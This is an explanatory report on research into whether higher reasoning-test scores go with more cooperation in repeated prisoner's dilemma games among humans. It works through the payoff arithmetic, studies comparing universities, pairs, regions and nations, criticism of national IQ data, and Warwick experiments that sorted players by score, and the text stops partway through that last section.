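# Cognitive ability and cooperation in repeated games among humans

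## Why can cooperation pay when a dilemma is repeated?

People who score higher on tests of abstract reasoning often sustain more cooperation when they play a dilemma many times with the same partner. When the dilemma is played only once, or everyone knows in advance which round is the last, they may cooperate no more than other people, and sometimes less. Most of the evidence comes from students playing the prisoner's dilemma for small sums. Interpreting it requires knowing why a player who cares only about money would cooperate in that game.

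### The game and its payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs in the main experiments on reasoning ability go back to Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, who had 266 undergraduates at New York University play for points worth $0.006 each. In the version that later researchers adopted, a player earns the following:

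| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

Suppose two strangers play this game once and never meet again (a one-shot game). Defecting pays 50 instead of 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. Economists say that defection dominates because it pays more whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 25 each, when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

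However, exploiting a cooperator gains a player only 2 extra points, while defecting against a defector saves 13. With these numbers, avoiding being exploited is a much stronger reason to defect than exploiting someone else, and this difference matters once the game repeats.

### Repetition without a known end

To repeat the game, experimenters usually let chance decide when it stops. After each round a computer draws a random number, and with a fixed probability that everyone knows, the same pair plays again. This continuation probability, written δ, was either 0.5 or 0.75 in Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions. The single game played in each round is the stage game, and the whole run of rounds with one partner is a supergame. A supergame lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, so two rounds at δ = 0.5 and four at δ = 0.75. When it ends, each player gets a new partner and starts afresh. (Economists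 call these games "infinitely repeated", because for a player who simply adds up expected earnings, the chance of stopping works like a discount on future income in a game that never ends.)

In a repeated game, a player chooses a strategy, which is a full plan for what to do after every possible history of play, rather than a single move. The simplest is Always Defect. Grim Trigger (Grim) cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the supergame. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it punishes a defection but returns to cooperation when the partner does. Both Grim and Tit-for-Tat are forms of conditional cooperation, meaning that they cooperate as long as the partner does and answer defection with defection. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*,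 rank strategies by harshness, meaning how quickly they punish and how reluctantly they forgive. Always Defect is the harshest, followed by Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate.

There are infinitely many other strategies, but when Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated which strategies their experienced players were following, Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat alone accounted for 80 percent of the data.

Now take two players who both use Grim. As long as neither deviates, each earns 48 in every round. A player who defects at some point gets 50 in that round and 25 in every later one, since the partner never cooperates again and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. To compare the two paths, put both on a per-round basis. The current round makes up a fraction 1−δ of the expected length of play that remains, and the later rounds make up the fraction δ. Staying with cooperation is at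 least as good as defecting if

48 ≥ (1−δ) × 50 + δ × 25.

The right-hand side equals 50 − 25δ, so the condition becomes 25δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.08. An 8 percent chance of another round is enough for the threat of Grim to outweigh a gain of 2 points. In general, the threshold is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (here 50 − 48) divided by the difference between the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and the payoff from joint defection (50 − 25). Dal Bó and Fréchette also ran sessions in which joint cooperation paid only 40 or 32 points, for which the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.72.

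Above the threshold, a pair of Grim players is in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of Always Defect players is also in equilibrium, since someone who tries cooperating with a partner who never will gets 12 instead of 25. Theory therefore allows both full cooperation and full defection at δ = 0.5 and at δ = 0.75, and the payoffs alone are not enough to predict which one a group will end up with.

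### How many cooperators are enough?

What a selfish player should do depends on whom she expects to meet. Suppose she has no feelings about her partner's earnings, wants the highest expected total, and believes that some share *p* of the people in the room are conditional cooperators while the rest always defect. Her choice is between Grim and Always Defect. (Tit-for-Tat would give the same results as Grim here, because the two behave identically against a partner who always cooperates or always defects, and both hand an Always Defect player one profitable round.)

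At δ = 0.75 the expected supergame has four rounds. If the partner is a conditional cooperator, Grim earns 4 × 48 = 192 points in expectation. Always Defect earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the three expected rounds that follow, a total of 125. Cooperating is worth 67 points more. If the partner always defects, Grim earns 12 and then 75, or 87 in all, while Always Defect earns 100. Now cooperating costs 13 points. Grim is the better bet when

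67*p* > 13(1−*p*),

which means *p* > 13/80, or about 16 percent.

At δ = 0.5, a supergame lasts two rounds on average. Grim earns 96 points against a conditional cooperator and Always Defect earns 50 + 25 = 75, so Grim's advantage shrinks to 21 points. Its loss against a defector is still 13 points, because the player is exploited only once however long the supergame lasts. The break-even share of conditional cooperators is therefore 13/(13 + 21) = 13/34, or about 38 percent.

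So the shorter horizon leaves cooperation possible in equilibrium but makes it a much riskier investment. Dal Bó and Fréchette's six treatments suggest that this risk matters a good deal to actual players:

| Points for joint cooperation | δ | Break-even share of conditional cooperators | Cooperation rate, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | 76% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 59% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | 35% |
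| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 18% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 20% |
| 32 | 0.5 | cooperation never pays | 10% |

The cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative, falls almost steadily as the break-even share rises. Proto and his co-authors later studied reasoning ability in the settings in the first and third rows. In both, 57 percent of players cooperated in the first round of the first supergame. The rates diverged as players learned from experience how their partners behaved. Players whose last partner had opened with cooperation were more likely to open with cooperation themselves in the next supergame, as one would expect if they were revising their estimate of *p*.

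At δ = 0.75, a selfish player should cooperate even if they are quite pessimistic about other people, but many players did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed 15 experimental papers in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and asked why some people fail to see that starting a cooperative relationship would be highly profitable. Differences in reasoning ability are one possible explanation.

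All of this depends on there being no known last round. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can reward or punish the other afterwards, so they treat it as a one-shot game and both defect. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, assumes that both players are rational and that each knows the other is, as Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017) note in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*. Real players often cooperate for a while in such finitely repeated games, and Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that how much they cooperate at the start varies with the game's parameters, which would not happen if players followed backward induction fully. When the game ends at random, there is no known last round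 from which the argument can start.

### Measuring ability

Most of the experiments measure ability with puzzles made of shapes. In the best-known test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing and picks the piece that completes the pattern. Proto and colleagues (2022) used the Advanced version, with 36 puzzles of rising difficulty, eight possible answers per puzzle, and a 30-minute limit. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues gave their Spanish students a related test of abstract reasoning with 40 items and a 20-minute limit. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) used a free 11-item matrix test that resembles Raven's.

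Matrix tests measure fluid intelligence, the ability to work out relationships and rules in unfamiliar material. Scores correlate strongly with general intelligence and with performance on other complex tasks. Because the puzzles contain no words, vocabulary and schooling should matter less than they do in an exam. The puzzles also involve no other people, so the scores do not directly measure whether someone can guess what a partner will do, still less whether she wishes the partner well. In Gill and Rosokha's sample of 394 students, none of five personality factors, including kindness and trust, had a correlation as large as 0.1 with the matrix score.

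Effort is a harder problem. Paying people for right answers tends to raise scores, so an unpaid test partly measures willingness to try. To limit this, Proto and colleagues paid one euro for a correct answer on each of three randomly drawn puzzles. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, paid nothing for right answers so that their results would be comparable with the psychological literature. The two teams cite different findings on whether payment affects the scores of people with above-average intelligence or those in the lower tail. Someone who concentrates on dull puzzles for no reward may also concentrate better on a repeated game, and a correlation between test scores and play in the game would then partly reflect diligence.

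Other studies have no puzzle scores and use the SAT, the American college admission test, as a rough substitute. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.48 between actual SAT scores and Raven's Advanced Matrices, so the two share a little under a quarter of their variance. In their own sample, where students reported their SAT scores from memory, the correlation with the Raven score was 0.27.

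"High" and "low" are also relative in this literature, because researchers typically split a pool of university students at the median. In the 2022 experiment, estimated IQs ranged from 76 to 106 in the lower group and from 102 to 127 in the upper group, so many of the "low" scorers were close to the average of the general population.

### A person's score and the group's average

In a repeated game, each person's best choice, and the income it brings, depends on what the others do. The claim that groups with higher average scores cooperate more is therefore separate from the claim that people with higher scores cooperate more. In a one-person task such as solving puzzles, the group result would simply be the sum of the individual results.

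When δ = 0.75, a player can gain more from joining a more cooperative group than from switching to a better strategy. In a group where half the members are conditional cooperators and half always defect, Always Defect earns about 28 points per round and conditional cooperation about 35. A defector who works this out and switches gains about 7 points. A conditional cooperator who moves from this group to one where nine in ten cooperate conditionally gains about 10, as her earnings rise from about 35 to about 45 with no change in her strategy or cognitive ability. She also cooperates more often, because she meets fewer defections to punish.

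Amodest effect of each person's score could also produce a large gap between groups. If people in one group are slightly more likely to keep a cooperative run going, their partners see more cooperation, raise their estimate of *p*, and open with cooperation more often in the next supergame. In a mixed pool, by contrast, high and low scorers face the same partners and adapt to the same behavior, so the effect of a person's own score may look weak even if the average score of the pool matters a lot.

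This helps explain why findings in the literature seem to conflict. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that intelligence, altruism, patience or gender systematically affects cooperation where cooperation can be an equilibrium, but they had only one such experiment on intelligence. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues reviewed studies that relate individuals' scores to their own choices and reported mostly weak or null results, yet they found that a pair's average score does predict how much the pair cooperates. Separating the effect of a player's own score from that of their partners' scores requires having people with similar scores play with different partners. Proto and colleagues did this by sorting some players into high- and low-scoring sessions, where behavior diverged over time, and mixing others together.

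### Kinder, or more skilful?

If higher scorers do cooperate more in repeated games, one possible reason is that they care more about what happens to the other person. The psychology paper *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* sets out the case for this. Helping someone requires an accurate understanding of what they need, so intelligent people should be better placed to do it. The paper cites studies that link cognitive ability to charitable giving, trust, and generosity in economic games. It also cites cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, as though this were the same kind of behavior as donating.

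That step needs an argument because, as the arithmetic above shows, even a player with no concern for anyone else should cooperate at δ = 0.75 if she thinks that one partner in five will reciprocate. The rival explanation is that higher scorers want the same things as everybody else but pursue them more skilfully. They might see the value of the longer relationship sooner, read their partners better, or make fewer slips in carrying out a plan. This report calls skill at finding and carrying out the play that best serves one's own goals strategic competence, as distinct from a cooperative disposition, which is a readiness to benefit others even when doing so lowers one's own payoff.

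The two interpretations imply different behaviour when cooperating lowers a player's earnings, as in one-shot games and in a last round that the player knows is the last. A kinder player should still cooperate more than other people in these cases, while a player who is only more skilful should defect at least as often as they do.

There is some evidence about why people cooperate, whatever their cognitive test scores. In *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014), 278 people played repeated dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, and then each divided $6 with a stranger from a later session. The benefit of cooperation varied across four versions of the game. In the version least favorable to cooperation, where Always Defect was the only equilibrium, people who gave more to the stranger also cooperated more. In the other three, generosity did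 not predict cooperation. When asked for their reasons, a large majority rated their own long-run earnings above helping the partner or doing the right thing. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, players could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last. They cooperated less if it was, and few cooperated in a last round even when told that their partner was cooperating.

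High scorers could still be an exception. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. The answers of the high- and low-scoring groups did not differ significantly, but two debriefing questions are weak evidence about motives. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with computerized partners, examines the distinction through behavior. Cognitive differences between players predicted whether they played optimally or made errors, while non-cognitive differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation.

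First-round choices are harder to interpret. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025), a large replication of the 2022 experiment, again found no correlation between intelligence and cooperation in the first round of a repeated game. If higher scorers were simply kinder, one would expect them to cooperate more in that round, before any partner has done anything to deserve punishment. But the result is also hard to explain by skill, since a shrewd player facing a break-even share of 16 percent should cooperate at the start. Skill can account for it only if much of the advantage lies in what people learn from their partners, or in how reliably they keep cooperating once cooperation has begun.

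## Do universities, pairs and regions with higher test scores cooperate more?

Before anyone sorted players into groups by reasoning score, researchers compared students at different universities, pairs who happened to play together, and people in different regions and countries. The groups with higher scores usually cooperated more, but they also differed in other ways, and it is harder to tell which difference mattered when the groups are larger.

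### Universities

American universities differ widely in their students' entrance scores, and since the 1950s researchers have had students at dozens of them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. For *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), the economist Garett Jones collected 36 of these experiments, run between 1959 and 2003 but nearly all before 1978, and matched each one with the average admission test score at the university where it took place.

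Jones (2011) reports in *National IQ and National Productivity* that students cooperated more at schools with higher average SAT scores. For every additional 100 points, the joint cooperation rate (the share of rounds in which both players cooperate) was 4.6 to 8 percentage points higher, depending on how he set up the analysis. His estimates imply a rate of about 30 percent at a typical school and 51 percent at an elite one. The link held when he controlled for whether the students played for cash, whether they could see each other, and whether the school was private or public.

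One weakness is that Jones used SAT averages from 2006 for games that students had mostly played at least 28 years earlier. A university that was easy to get into in 1965 may have been very selective by 2006. If such changes were random, they would weaken a real correlation rather than create a false one, so the dates alone can't explain the result. A more serious problem is that the result based on 2006 scores gets weaker when private schools are controlled for. Private universities tend to have wealthier students and a different campus life, which may explain some of the apparent effect of test scores.

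The experiments also differed in design. Dal Bó and Fréchette moved the cooperation rate from 10 to 76 percent among students at one university just by changing the payoffs and the continuation probability. That range is about three times as wide as the gap Jones predicts between typical and elite schools. If researchers at selective universities happened to choose designs that favor cooperation, their students would look more cooperative for that reason alone. Jones controlled for some features of the experiments, but 36 data points are too few for many controls.

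Even a perfectly measured correlation across universities would not show whether individual students with higher scores cooperate more. Suppose that students at one university average 1000 on the SAT and cooperate 30 percent of the time, while students at another average 1300 and cooperate 50 percent of the time. The difference is 6.7 percentage points of cooperation per 100 SAT points, which is within Jones's range. Yet within each university, the students with the highest scores might cooperate no more often than those with the lowest. The whole gap could come from something that everyone at the second university shares, such as an expectation that fellow students will reciprocate.

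The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring individual behavior from group averages. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less literate than the native-born. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate.

Jones later revised his data in a 2013 working paper whose subtitle includes the phrase "corrected and extended datasets". Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, including Jones, cite both versions for the finding that cooperation is higher at universities with higher scores. The corrections apparently did not change the direction of the result, but the 2008 figures are best treated as rough estimates.

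### Pairs of players

Testing both players in each pair avoids several of these problems. Everyone can play the same game under the same rules, and the researcher has a score for each player instead of a school average.

The earliest such study, *"Wash-In," "Wash-Out," and Systemic Effects in Extended Prisoner's Dilemma* (Terhune, 1974), set out to examine how players' motives shaped the course of the game. Terhune matched partners by their dominant motive (achievement, affiliation or power) and had each pair play 150 rounds for money. He also had their scores on the Wonderlic, a short test of general ability. The correlation between a pair's average score and its joint cooperation was 0.1, which was not statistically significant.

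The correlation was stronger among twins. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, recruited 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, to test whether closer relatives cooperate more. Each person played 100 rounds against their twin, knowing who their partner was. A pair's average IQ correlated at 0.31 with joint cooperation and at −0.27 with joint defection, and both were significant.

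The correlation would probably be smaller among strangers. Twins tend to have similar IQs, so the averages of twin pairs are more spread out than those of random pairs, in which a high scorer often has a lower-scoring partner. If twins' scores correlate at 0.8, for example, the standard deviation of the pair averages is about 95 percent of the standard deviation for individuals, compared with 71 percent for random pairs. A wider spread produces a higher correlation even if each IQ point has the same effect. Twins also usually share a childhood home, and whatever raised both their scores may also have affected how well they get along. Finally, they have a relationship to protect after the experiment.

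Al-Ubaydli and colleagues avoided both problems by pairing students at George Mason University randomly and anonymously. Each pair played ten rounds, and the screen showed the current round and the total, so everyone knew which round was last. In each round, both players earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $1.50 and the cooperator earned nothing. The students took a 60-item Raven's test after the games, so that the test could not influence how they played.

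Cooperation started at 52 percent in the first round and fell to 23 percent in the last. Over the whole game, individuals cooperated 40 percent of the time and pairs achieved joint cooperation in 22 percent of rounds. The estimates below, in percentage points, are for a reasoning score one standard deviation higher, without other personal traits in the analysis:

| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error |
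|---|---|---|
| A player's own cooperation, all rounds | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| A player's own cooperation, first round | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Joint cooperation, when both partners score higher | 10 | 4.6 |
| A player's cooperation in round two, after both cooperated in round one | 28 | 12 |

The estimate for pairs is significant at the 5 percent level and hardly changes after controlling for patience, risk tolerance, personality, age and gender. Two partners who each score one standard deviation above the mean would cooperate jointly in about 32 percent of rounds instead of 22 percent. Other traits mattered about as much. With all these controls, a pair's average openness to new experience had a slightly larger coefficient than its reasoning score (12 against 9.6), and pairs of men cooperated more than other pairs.

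Joint cooperation can increase without people cooperating more. If partners only became better at matching each other's moves, rounds in which one cooperated and the other defected would become a mix of joint cooperation and joint defection, and the overall cooperation rate could stay the same.

Earnings help to distinguish a real increase in cooperation from better matching. If ten percentage points more joint cooperation replaced joint defection, a pair's income would rise by $1.50 over the ten rounds. Better matching alone, with mixed rounds replaced equally by joint cooperation and joint defection, would slightly lower income, because a mixed round pays the pair $1.50, while a jointly cooperative round ($2) and a jointly defecting one ($0.50) average $1.25. The estimated gain was $1.10, or $1.30 with all the controls, which fits a real increase in cooperation better than improved matching.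 But the standard errors are about $0.70, so neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The last row of the table suggests that the difference between pairs arises after both players have cooperated. Higher scorers were no more likely to start by cooperating, but they were more likely to continue after a round of joint cooperation. This matters because joint cooperation tended to last. After a round of it, a player cooperated again 82 percent of the time. But the evidence is thin, because only 51 players were in this situation and the statistical method behind the 28-point figure could use just 25 of them. A simpler method that used all 51 and the full set of controls gave 11 points, which was not significant at the 5 percent level.

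In *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*, an excerpt from his book *Hive Mind*, Jones argues that smarter groups cooperate because people with higher IQs are better at following Robert Axelrod's advice for repeated dilemmas. Axelrod, a political scientist, advises players to be patient, be pleasant (start off by cooperating), and be perceptive about what game they are playing.

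The experiment he ran with Al-Ubaydli and Weel supports only part of this. A pair's average patience, which the researchers measured by offering each student a choice between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later, did not predict joint cooperation. That may be because the whole game was over within minutes, so nobody had to wait for the benefits of cooperating. Reasoning scores did not predict opening with cooperation either, which does not fit well with the idea that higher scorers are more pleasant. The experiment does support perceptiveness, or something close to it, since high scorers seem to have been better at recognizing a cooperative partner and sustaining cooperation.

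The same students also played a ten-round stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both choose "stag" but a player who chooses it alone does badly. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner chooses stag gains nothing by choosing otherwise. Reasoning scores did not predict whether individuals or pairs chose stag. If higher scorers cooperated more in the dilemma because they were friendlier or more willing to take a chance on others, they should also have chosen stag more often. This too suggests that ability helps with something specific to the dilemma, where a player can always gain in the current round by defecting.

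### Why do individual scores predict so little?

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the link between ability and cooperation may be "emergent", appearing only when higher-scoring players meet. Several of the earlier studies they review also found little at the individual level. Hirsh and Peterson (2009) found no significant relationship between Wonderlic scores and cooperation in another ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Matthew Jones (2012) used a dilemma with three moves instead of two. He found some sign that students with ACT scores in roughly the top sixth cooperated more and those in the bottom sixth less, but most of his analyses showed no relationship. Yi and colleagues (2005) had people play against a computer without paying them for good play, and found a positive but insignificant correlation between IQ and cooperation.

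Results were similarly weak in trust games, in which one player decides whether to send money to another, who then decides how much to return. Van den Bos and colleagues (2010) tested people aged 9 to 25 and found that Raven scores correlated at 0.14 with sending money and 0.17 with returning it, neither significant at the 5 percent level. In a study by Ben-Ner and Halldorsson (2010), higher-IQ students reported slightly more trust but reciprocated slightly less, and neither result was significant.

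The review includes positive findings. Putterman and colleagues (2011) studied a public goods game at Brown University, in which group members pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Students with higher IQs contributed more over the first four of 24 periods. According to Jones, they were also more likely to vote for a rule that penalized low contributors. Early contributions in a long game can be an investment in other people's goodwill, so they don't show whether someone is generous. In a German experiment, smarter players paid more into a pot that was worth something only if contributions reached a threshold. Jones similarly concedes that they may have been kind, or may have calculated that their money had a good chance of determining whether the group reached the threshold.

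Most of the null results are compatible with a small positive effect. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 at the usual significance level. The analysis of the George Mason experiment included 167 players, and the correlation between their reasoning scores and their own cooperation was 0.11, about the same as the correlation Terhune found for pairs. That sample is too small to show reliably whether the true effect is zero or small.

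Individuals should also show a smaller effect than pairs, because high and low scorers in a mixed pool face the same partners. Suppose a player's cooperation rate rises by *b* points for each standard deviation of her own score, and by *c* points for each standard deviation of her partner's. A comparison of individuals then measures only *b*. A comparison of pairs measures *b* + *c*, because both scores rise together. A comparison of universities measures *b* + *c* plus the effect of everything else that students at a high-scoring university share.

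If the extra joint cooperation in the George Mason experiment reflects an equal rise in each player's cooperation rate, the estimates make *b* about 2.6 and *b* + *c* about 10, so *c* would be about 7. A partner's score would then affect a player's cooperation nearly three times as much as the player's own score. This could happen if, for instance, high scorers are good at keeping other people cooperative without being much more cooperative themselves. Jones evidently takes the difference seriously, since his 2011 paper describes a pair's IQ as "five times more important" than an individual's, citing an earlier, unpublished version of the results.

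But both estimates are imprecise. Each lies only about one standard error from 5 points, so the true figure could be 5 in both cases. Then *c* would be zero, there would be no emergent effect, and the estimates would differ only by chance. Only one estimate is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two differ from each other. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that higher-scoring pairs cooperate more, but much weaker evidence that the pair matters several times as much as the person.

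Terhune's weak result could count against even the first of these claims, but it may be an imprecise estimate of a modest effect, from a single study designed to test motives. This seems at least as likely as the explanation Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest, that people learn so much over 150 rounds that their initial differences in ability stop mattering. Their explanation does not fit well with the twins, whose correlation was three times as large over 100 rounds, or with the 2022 experiment by Proto and colleagues, in which high- and low-scoring groups moved further apart as they gained experience.

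### Regions that play the same game

Comparisons of regions face the same problems as comparisons of universities, but researchers can at least run a game with the same rules and payoffs in each place. In *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?* (2016), Bigoni, Bortolotti, Casari, Gambetta and Pancotto did this in northern and southern Italy and found that northerners cooperated more than southerners.

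Southern Italian pupils also score lower than northern ones on PISA, the OECD's international school tests. Comparing regional averages would therefore show that the higher-scoring region cooperates more, as Jones found with universities, but it would not establish that reasoning ability explains the gap in cooperation.

A second experiment, reported in *At the Root of the North–South Cooperation Gap in Italy* (Bigoni, Bortolotti, Casari and Gambetta, 2019), points to a different explanation. It separated people's preferences from their expectations of others. Southerners had the same prosocial preferences as northerners, but they were more pessimistic about whether other people would cooperate and more averse to risks that depend on another person's choice.

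Pessimism of this kind can keep cooperation low without any difference in ability. In the repeated game with a break-even share of 38 percent, a selfish player should cooperate if she expects half of her partners to reciprocate, but defect if she expects only a quarter to. If most of her neighbors share her expectation, it will probably prove correct. Ability could still play some part, perhaps by affecting how people form their expectations or how quickly they revise them. But the Italian results show how a region can have lower scores and less cooperation without the first causing the second.

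### From pairs to nations

Jones extends the argument to differences in wealth between countries. He starts from a puzzle that he calls "the paradox of IQ" in *Hive Mind*. Within a country, people who score 15 IQ points higher earn only about 15 percent more. Between countries, according to his 2011 paper, the same 15-point difference goes with 150 percent higher productivity. He argues that people benefit from the abilities of those around them, so a nation's average score matters far more than a person's own.

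Cooperation is one of several ways he thinks this happens. The others include higher saving, support for market-friendly policies, and production processes in which one worker's mistake can ruin everyone's output. He points out that courts and contracts are expensive, so much of economic life depends on people keeping their word when they could gain by breaking it. Politics is similar, as when rival parties compromise or generals refrain from a coup. If higher-scoring pairs sustain more cooperation in the laboratory, he argues, higher-scoring nations should have more trustworthy businesses and governments. Across the Asian countries in his data, average IQ accounts for about half of the variation in a World Bank ranking of business regulation.

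*Hive Mind* describes two negotiation experiments at Vanderbilt University. When students haggled over a single price, their scores on a business school admission test did not predict how well they did. When they negotiated a complicated contract between a mall developer and a department store, pairs with higher average scores found more ways to increase the total value of the deal. As in the dilemma experiments, the benefit went to the pair. However, these results concern skill at finding good agreements and provide little evidence about whether people keep them.

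Much of the criticism of the national argument concerns its data. The 2011 paper relies on national IQ estimates by the psychologist Richard Lynn and his co-authors. According to an LSE blog post (2023), Lynn based Angola's figure on 19 people and Eritrea's entirely on children in orphanages. He never gave a method for choosing samples from the published literature, and a review of cognitive tests in sub-Saharan Africa found signs that he had selected samples with lower scores. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, Jelte Wicherts, a methodologist who co-wrote a critique in 2010, describes the original work as unsystematic and biased towards Lynn's expectations.

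Some journals have acted on these criticisms. A Royal Society journal retracted a 2010 paper by Eppig, Fincher and Thornhill on IQ and infectious disease because of problems with Lynn's data, as Retraction Watch reports in *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024). Jones had cited the paper as an example of other fields using the data. Rebecca Sear, the psychologist who raised the concerns, wants journals to retract every paper that uses Lynn's database. She has counted 174 such studies and written to 18 journals, but her efforts have led to only two retractions.

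Warne (2022) defends the data against critics, saying that the latest version, which Lynn produced with David Becker, corrects errors and removes samples that were poorly documented or should never have been included. Wicherts accepts that Becker fixed some problems but thinks many of the basic flaws remain, and he advises against using the figures until someone has validated them rigorously.

Jones defends Lynn's IQ estimates by arguing that Lynn usually took the median of several studies, and that the estimates correlate with scores on international mathematics and science tests. The correlation supports the estimates for countries that have taken those tests, but fewer countries have test scores than IQ estimates, so this check cannot cover every country where the IQ samples are weak.

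*Hive Mind* avoids some of the difficulty by opening with PISA and similar school tests. Richer countries also score higher on these, so the correlation between test scores and wealth does not depend on Lynn's figures. But wealth may itself raise scores, since rich countries can pay for better schools, nutrition and health care, and Jones describes evidence that lead, arsenic and iodine deficiency lower them. He replies that East Asian countries had high scores before they became rich, but here he relies on Lynn's data again.

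The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, whose work with school tests Jones uses, had also noticed that scores are much more strongly related to growth between countries than to earnings within them. They thought the simple comparison between countries overstated the causal effect. Jones suggests that the difference might instead measure how much people benefit from their neighbors' skills, an explanation that fits the same data.

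Comparing countries, like comparing universities, mixes the effects of people's own scores and their partners' scores with the effects of everything else that members of a group share. For countries, this includes laws, history, natural resources and how much people trust each other. Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider found that IQ still predicted prosperity in hundreds of analyses that controlled for factors such as region, religion and openness to trade. But these controls might not capture a difference in expectations like the one in Italy. The country comparisons also use income or the quality of institutions as a substitute for measuring cooperation directly.

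Jones notes that the average wages of immigrants to the United States from different Asian countries differ by only around 20 to 30 percent, although productivity in their home countries differs far more. He takes this as a sign that the people around a worker matter more than her own ability. Differences in laws, capital or trust could also explain the pattern, because migrants leave those behind too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change a group's average score while keeping its surroundings the same, which is possible with groups of students but not with countries.

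## What happens when players are sorted into groups by reasoning score?

In experiments published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019, Proto and colleagues gave University of Warwick students a reasoning test, then put the higher scorers in one session and the lower scorers in another. Both groups played the same games for the same stakes. In a prisoner's dilemma where another round was likely, the two groups played similarly at first, but their play later diverged widely. To find out why, the researchers also varied the probability of another round, the game, and the trait they used to sort people.

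### The design

The 792 participants were mostly Warwick students and earned about £20 each. On the first day they had 30 seconds for each of 30 Raven's matrices. The researchers paid for correct answers on three of the matrices, as they later did in the 2022 experiment, and never described the task as an intelligence test. Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire, and most chose between lotteries so that the researchers could measure their attitude to risk.

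The participants returned two days later to play. In the main treatment, 130 students played the prisoner's dilemma that pays 48 points for joint cooperation, with a continuation probability of 0.75. Within each batch of recruits, those who scored above the median went to one session and the rest to another. The high-score groups averaged 20.1 correct answers and the low-score groups 14.4. After each supergame, the computer paired everyone anonymously with a random new partner from the same session.

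The two sets of players did not differ significantly in age, sex, attitude to risk or any of five personality traits. In the first pair of sessions, however, 8 of the 14 high scorers were economics students, compared with 4 of the 16 low scorers. Some of the economics students may have come across the game in a lecture. The researchers excluded economics students from the later pairs of sessions.

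Players did not know why they were in a particular session. When the researchers later asked roughly 100 of them, only one or two mentioned intelligence. This matters because players who knew that everyone in the room had scored well, or badly, might have started with different expectations about how many would reciprocate. In two extra sessions, the researchers did reveal each player's score and the session average. Cooperation looked much the same, but two sessions are too few to rule out an effect.

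In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) gave some players information about their own and their partner's scores. Higher scorers cooperated less when they knew about the difference, and lower scorers more often cooperated while their partner did not. The Warwick results therefore describe people who learn about each other only through play. Colleagues or neighbors, who usually have some impression of each other's abilities, might behave differently.

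### Cooperation when another round is likely

At δ = 0.75, the high-score and low-score groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five supergames. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-score groups and stayed at about 40 percent in the low-score groups. Over all rounds, high scorers cooperated 69 percent of the time and low scorers 43 percent. High scorers earned 38.5 points per round, compared with 33.2 for low scorers, and their lead in total earnings was larger because they also played more rounds.

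The gap went in this direction in all four pairs of sessions. It was smallest in the second pair, where one very slow player held up the high-score session and left the group with little time to learn. The random stopping rule is unlikely to explain the gap, because the low-score groups happened to get longer supergames at the start, which should have encouraged them to cooperate.

Four pairs is a small number. People in the same session react to one another, so a session of 16 players is closer to one observation than to 16. If sorting made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go either way, the high scorers would come out ahead in all four pairs one time in 16. Chance is less plausible than that calculation implies, because it ignores the size of the gap. The same team later repeated the comparison with students in Heidelberg.

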